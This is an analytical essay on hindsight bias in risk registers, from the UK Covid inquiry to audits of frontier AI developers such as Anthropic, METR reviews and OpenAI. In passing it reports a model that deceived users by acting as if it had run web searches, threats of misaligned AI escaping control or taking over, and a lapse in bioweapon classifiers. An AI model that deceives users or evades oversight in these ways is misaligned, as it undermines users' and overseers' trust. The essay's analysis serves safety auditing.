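Hallett is careful about hindsight in several places. She accepts expert evidence that it would have been unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. She warns that false alarms are costly and can make people cynical about later warnings, and says governments have to avoid both complacency and overreaction.

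Several departments and witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and she called the omission of one from the assessments "a fundamental error". Her conclusion is defensible, but a foreseeable event isn't always worth a register entry. An aircraft crash at Ashdown hospital is foreseeable too, and the hospital sensibly left it off its register. Hallett's finding therefore also depends on the evidence about the cut-off and the expert advice.

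Some of her other reasoning depends more on the outcome. She writes in her summary that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". But she also thinks influenza was the greatest risk, so it was the wrong pandemic only in the sense that another one came first. She calls the huge cost of Covid-19 proof that spending money on preparedness will cost far less than not spending it. One pandemic shows how large the loss can be, but the Hand formula also requires a probability and an estimate of how much harm the money would prevent.

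Hallett makes a similar mistake about the improvements that followed. In 2022 the government added more general pandemic scenarios to its assessment. She welcomes this change but says it "underlines the flaw" in the earlier scenarios. As with the chemical store, a register should change after a disaster even if the old one was reasonable. The 2022 change is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in 2017, although the 2013 advice is good evidence of one.

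Witnesses' admissions also need careful reading. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh government's most senior civil servant, agreed that its risk scores should have been higher "in hindsight". That could mean either that he has since learned more or that he should have known better at the time.

Hallett also endorses a Royal Academy of Engineering recommendation that likelihood should not be the main way of ranking risks, and adds that it should count for less because governments should plan for unlikely events too. A likelihood cut-off that ignores how many people would die is a poor rule. But multiplying likelihood by impact already gives unlikely catastrophes appropriate weight, and a government that paid little attention to likelihood would have no answer to someone who wanted it to plan for 10,000 imagined disasters.

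The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, covers decisions made during the pandemic, when governments had much more information. In a statement on the report, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". She bases this partly on what the UK's four governments knew at the time, including a worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of the population would be infected. This is the right kind of evidence, but governments can know of a worst case without expecting it. After swine flu killed 457 people in Britain in 2009 and 2010, an official review warned that people could mistake worst cases for predictions. To show that ministers should have acted sooner, the inquiry also needs the reports of spreading infection that reached them in February.

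Ministers may also have been misinformed about Britain's readiness. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* quotes Hallett's finding that they relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared. This makes their slowness easier to understand and shifts some of the criticism to the people who gave the assurances.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the finding that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the governments did and failed to do. This finding depends on what would have happened if they had acted differently. Even if the governments were too slow given the evidence they had, it doesn't follow that faster action would have avoided a lockdown, and hindsight can make an outcome seem inevitable.

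The inquiry's critics disagree about its main message. A commentary in UnHerd accepted that Britain had been badly prepared, but complained that the headlines about the first report seemed predetermined. It read the report as an attack on lockdowns that journalists had overlooked. The criticism from officials who called Covid-19 a black swan is more relevant to judging the register. They were right that no government can foresee everything, and HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) likewise warns that unforeseeable risks can emerge, but this does not excuse a specific omission that officials had good reason to avoid.

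### Judges that stopped learning before the disaster

Everyone who reviews Britain's 2017 risk register today knows about Covid-19. To get judgments made without knowledge of the outcome, researchers have begun to use language models with early training cutoffs as judges. A model's training cutoff is the date of its most recent training text, so a model with a cutoff before 2020 would have no information about Covid-19.

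Telling a current model to forget what happened is easier but doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on forecasting questions.

One paper found that models told to ignore an outcome in their training data did not behave like models that had never seen it, and it advises against testing forecasts on events from before a model's training cutoff. The students in Fischhoff's experiments had similar trouble ignoring the endings of the stories he gave them.

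The alternative is to train a model on old text only. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of chat models this way, each limited to data from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, one for each year, and checks the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicts text from different years. The predictions of the model with a 2020 cutoff became steadily worse for text written after that date, as expected if no later text had leaked into its training data.

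The same paper suggests how much later knowledge can matter. Models scored old news headlines, and the researchers measured the returns from trading on the scores. The average return was 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for one version without later knowledge and 33.0 with it, about a sixth higher. The researchers think better training data is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The result measures an unfair advantage in forecasting, not a tendency to blame people, but both come from knowing what happened next.

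*What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) comes closer to using a model as a judge. It compares how GPT-2, an older financial model and two current models rate the same 62,492 news summaries. GPT-2's original training text excluded links created after December 2017, and the researchers trained it further on records from before 2020. If only the current models rate a 2021 article in line with how a drug trial later turned out, their training data may have included the result. They may also be better at interpreting the article, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison alone can't isolate hindsight.

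Knowledge of the outcome can also leak in through the material. A current model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the summaries in that study, so it could have stressed details that later proved important. Search tools can also leak answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that a model asked to forecast a share price from an earlier date may find pages written after the answer was known. Its researchers removed suspect forecasts with a filter so cautious that about 80% of those removed were clean, and they concluded that leaks had not materially affected their results. *Hindcast* (2026) replaces live search with a frozen archive of Reddit posts from before the forecast date. The archive limits what a model can look up but not what it learned in training, so the method works best on questions settled after the model's release.

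To apply this to Britain's register, a reviewer could ask a model trained only on text from before 2017 how many people a new infectious disease might kill. Asking only about coronaviruses could hint that they matter, so the reviewer should mix the question with dozens about other hazards, including many that never happened. The model also wouldn't have the classified assessments or the 2013 advice unless the reviewer supplied them, and supplying only the documents that now look important would bring hindsight back in.

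Models with early cutoffs are also much weaker than the best current ones. Each yearly version of DatedGPT was trained on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments), a small fraction of what leading models use. If such a model had estimated 100 deaths in the worst case, that might show that the official estimate was reasonable in 2017, or only that the model had learned little about epidemics. The reviewer could check which is true by testing the model on other diseases whose later course she knows, provided she chooses them before seeing its answers.

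## What can these cases teach auditors of frontier AI developers?

No frontier AI developer has yet had a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or the Deepwater Horizon spill. An auditor reading a developer's risk register today can't know which omissions will turn out badly, so hindsight can't distort her view of them. But without large AI disasters to learn from, she must decide which lessons from hospitals, banks and oil wells apply to an AI company.

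### What auditors examine now

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet has the technical means to do that.

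Audits of this kind were still largely voluntary in late 2026. The law deals more directly with what developers must look for. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also search in a structured way for other serious risks, so an omission can itself breach the code. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine these developers from August 2026.

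California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require an independent audit. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve an AI system helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes disasters that happen in any other way, however many people they kill.

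Some developers also publish their own risk reports. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires the company to report regularly on how its models' capabilities, the main threats and its safeguards relate to one another. The policy sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. Anthropic's first report, in February 2026, deliberately focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", just as the British government's risk assessment is deliberately selective.

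The policy also provides for outside reviews of the reports. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has written several. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's account of a pilot exercise, assessed the dangers from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Three lessons that need only a clear case

Past disasters firmly support three lessons for auditors of frontier AI developers. Auditors can use each lesson to justify an audit question, but they may also be tempted to draw a finding from it that the cases don't support.

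| Lesson | Question it supports | Finding that would overreach |
|---|---|---|
| A capable organisation can leave out a disastrous risk | Which serious risks did you consider and leave out, and why? | Developers usually miss their worst risk |
| A risk can disappear or shrink between the first draft and the final document | Who changed this entry or estimate, and on what evidence? | The company softened this entry, so it is likely to have a disaster |
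| A register that looks complete is not enough | Can you show that this safeguard works everywhere the model runs? | Detailed risk lists do nothing to prevent harm |

Britain had respected scientists and a formal process for assessing risks, and still left out a large epidemic of a new disease. An auditor is therefore right to question even a developer with an excellent safety team. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's second report, from August 2026, criticises the company for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threat models. The EU code and SB 53 both name cyberattacks, so an auditor has good reason to ask why Anthropic left them out. The answer may be satisfactory, since Anthropic's policy is not meant to cover every obligation and the company deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

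The mechanisms are more useful because they suggest where auditors could look. In Australia, a danger to workers disappeared from a register between two drafts on the same morning. In Britain, a committee advised that it couldn't estimate the impact of a new disease, but officials recorded an estimate of about 200 deaths. An auditor can look for the same two changes by asking for dated drafts and comparing each published number with the advice behind it. Finding one wouldn't show that harm is likely, because nobody has counted how often organisations make such changes without harm following.

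The third lesson applies to any developer that claims to have considered enough threats. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument about misaligned AI on eight claims, including that "threat modeling is sufficient". Past cases give auditors good reason to test that claim, but no reason to presume it is false.

### The filters that were off for eleven months

British officials wrote year after year that the country had a national plan for SARS, but nobody could produce one when the Covid-19 inquiry asked. A similar problem at Anthropic came to light without a disaster.

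Anthropic relies on classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so no one would have seen a warning. The February report had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low without covering these platforms.

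Anthropic later had one of its models search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could have missed something, but as far as anyone knows the omission caused no harm, and omissions that cause no harm are rarely recorded.

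The omission seems to have been a mistake at the time, even though no harm resulted. Classifiers were one of Anthropic's main protections against this danger, and checking whether they ran on every route to its models didn't require knowing about any misuse. Ignoring the flood map at Carlow, the hospital where the river stayed low, was a similar mistake. Before calling Anthropic's omission negligent, an auditor would also want to know how hard the gap was to find and what other work the security staff were doing.

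Anthropic has since raised its rating of what the risk had been in February from very low to low. It also concluded that other, undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely. Both are sensible responses to new evidence, but they don't show how many such problems exist at Anthropic, let alone at other developers.

### Findings that need other evidence

An auditor who wants to claim that risk registers often fail needs to know about the registers that worked, and inquiries don't provide that information. To claim that some feature of a developer predicts failure, she needs comparisons like the ones between banks. The bank comparisons suggest some caution about obvious reforms. Banks that set up risk committees did not become safer on average, while banks whose chief risk officers had real influence had somewhat smaller losses on their worst days.

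Auditors can reasonably borrow a question from the bank cases, such as whether the head of safety has ever delayed a product. They would be going too far if they marked a developer down for having no chief risk officer. The evidence from banks is about falls in share prices, and some of the apparent benefit of having such an officer probably came from cautious owners.

Whether an omission at an AI developer is negligent depends on what the developer's own staff knew, what a precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Past cases such as Buncefield and Deepwater Horizon can't establish any of these facts.

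Papers on AI governance face the same limits when they borrow from other industries. Brundage and colleagues draw their lessons from industries with "more mature assurance regimes". This is a sensible way to find working examples of audits. But many industries adopted strict audits after a scandal, so choosing by maturity brings in many that had one and leaves out industries that had light checks and little trouble.

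Case selection affects some claims more than others. Enron and Wirecard had auditors and still collapsed, which is enough to show that hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee honest accounts. Brundage and colleagues also argue that letting companies assess themselves has "a checkered track record in many industries". That wording allows for successes, and estimating how often self-assessment fails would require counting them too. The case for outside auditors doesn't depend on that count, because a company that profits from a good assessment has an obvious reason to judge itself generously.

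A 2025 paper that grades developers' safety policies takes its standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Aviation has become very safe over decades in which it introduced better engines, better training, accident investigation and strict certification. Its record is much better evidence for these changes combined than for any single standard an AI auditor might take from it.

### A review that didn't wait for a disaster

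METR has twice criticised Anthropic's account of how much AI might speed up AI research. A large enough speed-up could make other threats arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

In May 2026, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of the February report, which had put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at very low. According to METR, the evidence about the model's abilities came mainly from a survey of 16 staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the total, as a no.

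METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. An auditor who judged the report only by whether its conclusion was right would have passed it.

The same review warned that the report overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could do all the research itself. To judge how much credit this warning deserves, impressive as it looks now, one would also have to count METR's warnings that did not come true.

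By the August report, the dispute was about a number. Under Anthropic's policy, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated research if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double speed multiplies them by 9 × 9, or 81.

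METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the evidence. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

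The public wording was compatible with the estimate of 1.97 but did not show how close that was to two. If the true figure was equally likely to be above or below 1.97, the chance that it exceeded two was only slightly under half. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance but not make it negligible. As with the British estimate of 200 deaths, the published statement was firmer than the uncertain estimate behind it. Anthropic's expectations also count under the policy, so an auditor should have asked in August what it expected for the autumn.

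This criticism is hard to dismiss as hindsight because it compares two versions of one report. But METR's reviewers did have some later knowledge. They had access to Anthropic's data until 29 October, and on the day they published the review they also published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. That may have made the August wording look worse to them than it would have in August.

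The October figure is also uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, staff estimated that their own work was about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

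Deep access made the main criticism possible. A few weeks earlier, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had reviewed another part of the August report for METR using only the report itself. Reviewers with only the report can find a weak argument, but they can't compare it with evidence the report leaves out.

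### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic planned changes to the February report after METR's criticisms, and METR revised its review to account for those changes. The company's public replies in the autumn mostly concerned METR's wider assessment of acceleration and were not hostile. Brinsa quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

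However, the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. White refused to give the committee the full text and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves outsiders less able to check METR's conclusion about October than its reasoning about August.

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing from early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, argued that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

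That announcement doesn't by itself show that the risk report was wrong when Anthropic published it in August, because the company had three more months of evidence by the time of the announcement, including results from newer models. New evidence can justify a large change of mind in someone whose earlier view was reasonable, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of METR's assessment must have made a mistake earlier. Some may have, since he points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had published an estimate of at least 1.5. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so some informed people did hold a low estimate.

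### Few companies, similar lists and fast change

Even a good lesson from another industry may not transfer to AI, and a future AI disaster will be harder to study than a bank failure because there are fewer companies to compare. Economists who studied Silicon Valley Bank could compare it with thousands of other banks, while METR's pilot covered only four companies. Suppose one of those four had a disaster and an investigator compared them on 100 features that had nothing to do with it, each of which half of all developers have. About 12 of those features would distinguish the failed company from the other three by chance.

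The companies' lists also overlap. The EU code, SB 53 and Anthropic's policy all cover AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and developers who follow the same rules will tend to list the same risks. If every developer leaves out the same danger, comparing their lists won't reveal it, just as comparing oil companies' spill plans couldn't explain BP's blowout. The overlap also means that a gap at one company is a good reason to check the others. Anthropic says it disclosed the problem with its classifiers partly for that reason.

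A risk register for frontier AI can also go out of date quickly, whereas a flood map can stay accurate for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so it roughly triples between a February report and an August one. The best public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If a particular danger required a model to complete an 80-hour task, a developer could reasonably leave it out of the register today and be wrong to leave it out in six months, without anyone having made a mistake in between.

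An auditor of an AI developer therefore has to ask when each decision to leave a risk off the register should expire. That question matters less for a hospital beside a river. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Better measurement won't necessarily solve the problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's models already do so well on its clearest tests that those tests no longer register improvements.

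### Disasters that leave nobody to investigate

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. People could not hold an inquiry after such an event, so the lessons of past disasters all come from less severe failures.

This affects the kind of lesson as well as the number of cases. After Buncefield, firefighters put out the fire, investigators recovered the faulty switch, and other depots changed their equipment. People who study only such disasters may come to assume that an organisation can always find the fault and do better next time. When a disaster would be irreversible, an auditor has to give much more weight to prevention than most inquiry reports do.

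The absence of such a disaster so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Survivors will always find a clean record, whether the danger was large or small, because such a disaster would leave nobody to observe it. Philosophers disagree about how much we should therefore discount our survival as evidence. Even without this problem, the clean record would be a poor guide, because AI is changing rapidly and most of the years without a disaster passed before today's models existed.

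### Do severe risks justify relying on failures anyway?

Some people would accept all these limits and still tell auditors to rely heavily on famous failures. They would argue that the worst AI risks are new and enormous, and that assembling a proper comparison group would mean waiting for several disasters. On this view, an auditor who studies unrepresentative failures wastes some time, but many people may die if she ignores relevant ones.

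As with the hypothetical plan for a rare epidemic, a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can justify a check that takes few resources, even if the auditor thinks the lesson behind it is probably irrelevant.

An audit team of ten people working for twelve weeks has about 4,800 hours, enough for 96 checks of 50 hours each. The team could draw thousands of possible checks from the history of industrial accidents. To choose among them, it needs to know which faults are common and which often lead to harm. A collection of failures can't provide that information, however severe the risk.

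Severity alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. A lesson that is probably irrelevant may still justify an easy check, but it would be a very poor basis for reporting that the developer neglected its duties because it had skipped the check.

The argument is weakest for the most novel risks, because they may look nothing like earlier disasters. British officials did learn from a past outbreak, but the lesson they took was that a new disease could do no worse than SARS. An auditor who relied on past failures in the same way could check for every fault that inquiries had found and still miss an unprecedented danger. She would do better to keep some of her 4,800 hours for questions that no past disaster suggests, such as what a model ten times as capable as the one she is auditing could do.

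## What should auditors record now so that later lessons are sounder?

If a frontier AI developer has a disaster in 2030, investigators will want to know which risks its staff and other developers had considered in 2027. They will find out only if someone records this beforehand. Investigators can check their account against dated records, although this won't eliminate hindsight bias. Auditors who visit developers regularly can collect these records from every company, including those that never have a disaster.

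### Risks that the developer rejected

To judge an omission, a reviewer needs to see the risks that people proposed and rejected, which the register itself leaves out. Suppose an invented developer lists risks with an exposure of at least $50,000 a year and keeps a record like this for each one it leaves off:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider uses a contractor's account to reach an unreleased model |
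| Date of decision | 3 March 2027 |
| Reason for leaving it off | Only 12 contractors have access, and all use hardware keys |
| Estimated chance | 0.5% a year |
| Estimated loss | $2 million |
| Reopen | On 1 September 2027, or if more than 50 contractors have access |

The exposure is $10,000 a year, so the developer leaves the risk off the register. In August an outsider gets in. If there are still 12 contractors, a reviewer can ask whether 0.5% was a sensible estimate for 12 people with hardware keys. If the company gave 3,000 contractors access in May and nobody reopened the entry, the March decision may have been fine, and the mistake may have been failing to revisit it in May.

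Writing 300 such records a year, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 hours. The legal risk may worry companies more than the time, because a note showing that staff considered a danger and dismissed it would help anyone who sued. Staff might respond by writing vague reasons or proposing fewer risks. An auditor can object to vague reasons while people still remember the discussion, and keep a copy so that nobody can rewrite the file later. A good reason on file would also help the company defend itself.

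In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI similarly commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Those conditions resemble the "reopen" line in the table. But the commitment covers only risks that the company has assessed and accepted, not those it decided not to assess.

A company can't record its reasons for rejecting a risk that nobody there thought of. An auditor could find some of these missed risks by compiling a list of dangers from other developers' registers and published warnings, then asking each company which ones it had considered.

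### The same questions on a fixed date

There are so few frontier developers that auditors could open every register every six months, without waiting for an incident, and read a random sample of the rejected risks. If a developer had rejected 300 risks, 10% of them for poor reasons, a sample of 30 would include at least one of the poor decisions about 96% of the time. Auditors should draw the sample themselves, because the developer has an incentive to show them its best work.

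She should also choose her questions in advance and ask every developer the same ones. With ten questions, investigators who compare one failed developer with three others would expect to find about one meaningless difference, compared with about 12 if they searched 100 features. A comparison of four companies would still be weak evidence, but the investigators would be less likely to mistake a coincidence for a cause.

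In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, OpenAI called for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability at frontier developers. The following month, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors based inside one company can collect detailed records, but they can't compare that company with others unless someone asks the same questions elsewhere. METR could do this more easily than most because it has already assessed four developers in a single exercise.

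### How little a quiet year proves

If a developer leaves 50 independent risks off its register, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of a year without a disaster is 0.999^50, or about 95%. If the developer has badly underrated these risks and each really has a 1% chance, the chance of a year without a disaster is still about 61%. Such a year is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the register is good as it is if the developer has underrated the risks this badly.

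| Years without a disaster | Chance if each risk is 0.1% | Chance if each risk is 1% | Odds in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 86% | 22% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 9.6 to 1 |
| 7 | 70% | 3% | 24 to 1 |

An auditor who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely would need seven quiet years to reach odds above 20 to 1 in favor of the lower figure. If she had started out thinking the higher figure three times as likely, she would need ten. Smaller errors take longer to detect, and she would need about 30 quiet years to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3% with the same confidence.

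A year with at least one disaster is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. It is about eight times as likely if each risk is 1%, so it would offset the evidence from between four and five quiet years.

Registers in this field can be out of date in six months, so seven years is far too long to wait. Four developers with similar omissions would accumulate seven company-years in under two years, but pooling them assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If all four use the same flawed safeguard, their years without a disaster provide closer to one company's worth of evidence than four.

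### Forecasts that someone can grade

Smaller events happen more often, so they can reveal a bad estimate sooner. Suppose that for each of the 50 omitted risks, a near miss is 20 times as likely as a disaster. The developer should then expect one near miss a year across all 50 risks if each has a 0.1% annual chance of disaster, and ten if that chance is 1%. A year with exactly one near miss would favour the lower figure by about 2,000 to 1, far more strongly than seven years without a disaster would.

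This assumes that near misses are 20 times as likely as disasters, a ratio nobody has measured for AI. The developer also has to notice its near misses, and a company with poor monitoring will record very few.

Auditors can grade forecasts of smaller events with the Brier score. For each event, they take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

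Suppose three auditors forecast ten minor events at a developer, such as a safeguard failing a routine check, and two of the events happen.

| Auditor | Forecast for the two that happened | Forecast for the eight that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Blake | 2% | 2% | 0.19 |
| Casey | 60% | 10% | 0.04 |

Avery was right about how many events would happen but couldn't tell which. Blake was too confident that nothing would go wrong. Casey did best by giving higher probabilities to the events that happened. Ten forecasts are too few to show lasting skill, but an auditor could make a hundred in a year.

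The Brier score works poorly for very rare events. If each of many risks has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.00990, and a forecast of 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998. The second forecast is too low by a factor of ten but scores almost as well. Auditors should therefore use the score mainly for events likely enough to happen several times in the sample.

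Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often the model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its tools. To do this, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply and counted the misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the figures from real use, although they had adjusted the method after the model's release.

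Their largest error was on the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Because they had recorded their forecasts in advance, they could not later claim to have expected the higher figure.

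Skill at forecasting common lapses may not extend to predicting catastrophes. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance would be about 10%.

### What near-miss systems have achieved

The aviation industry has collected reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

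The US aviation regulator responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system has received more than two million reports and sends out alerts about hazards it finds in them. Its effect on safety is hard to separate from the effects of aviation's other improvements. NASA cautions that because the reports are voluntary, the number about a problem doesn't show how common it is.

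The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by estimating how close each event came to an accident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. In March 1979 nearly the same valve failure and operator mistake led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That year the commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which makes these estimates.

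After a failure at a nuclear plant, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a mathematical model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. When inspectors found a deep cavity in Davis-Besse's reactor lid in 2002, the analysts put the increase in the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand, so the commission could treat the cavity as a serious event although nobody was hurt. AI auditors can't yet do the same calculation because nobody has a comparable model of how an AI developer's safeguards fail.

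Without such a calculation, people can easily misread near misses. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people rated a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck much like one whose mission had simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses were also more willing to take a risk than people who didn't, apparently because they took the near misses as a sign of safety.

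For each near miss, auditors should record what prevented the harm and whether it would probably do so again. A near miss is some evidence that an independent safeguard works if the safeguard stopped the event as intended, but it is evidence of danger if the river just happened to crest an inch below the generators.

The auditor should also compare each near miss with the version of the register that existed just before it. Suppose a developer has listed 60 risks and rejected 600. Over a year, 12 of the listed risks and five of the rejected ones lead to a near miss. The developer was good at choosing which risks to list, since 20% of the listed risks led to near misses, compared with 0.8% of the rejected ones. An investigator who looked only at the five rejected risks would see only mistakes. Part of the gap might arise because staff watch listed risks more closely, which is another reason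 to investigate a random sample of rejected risks.

Developers already learn from near misses in other ways. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model in limited internal use had behaved in ways its earlier tests hadn't captured. The company built new tests and a monitoring system, then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. This is good evidence about known failures, but because every situation was chosen for misbehaviour, the replay can't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

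### The auditor whose risk never happens

An auditor who insists on listing a risk may be penalised if nothing happens. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues studied this among financial auditors in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016). In their experiment, a staff member noticed a problem in a client's accounts and investigated it. Her judgement and actions were the same in every version, but supervisors rated her lower when the investigation found no misstatement (a material error in the accounts).

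A follow-up by Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in three more studies. Extra checks usually push an audit over budget, so the researchers tried recording in the budget file that justified scepticism had caused the overspend, but this didn't help. According to a summary by IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, the original effect appeared even when supervisors had approved the extra work themselves.

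Rewarding auditors for scepticism that finds nothing can backfire, although it is an obvious remedy. A study publicised by NC State (2021) found in three experiments that such rewards could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks, even when there were warning signs. The study's proposed explanation is that auditors see the reward as an unexpected gain and then become more cautious about taking a risk with their next evaluation.

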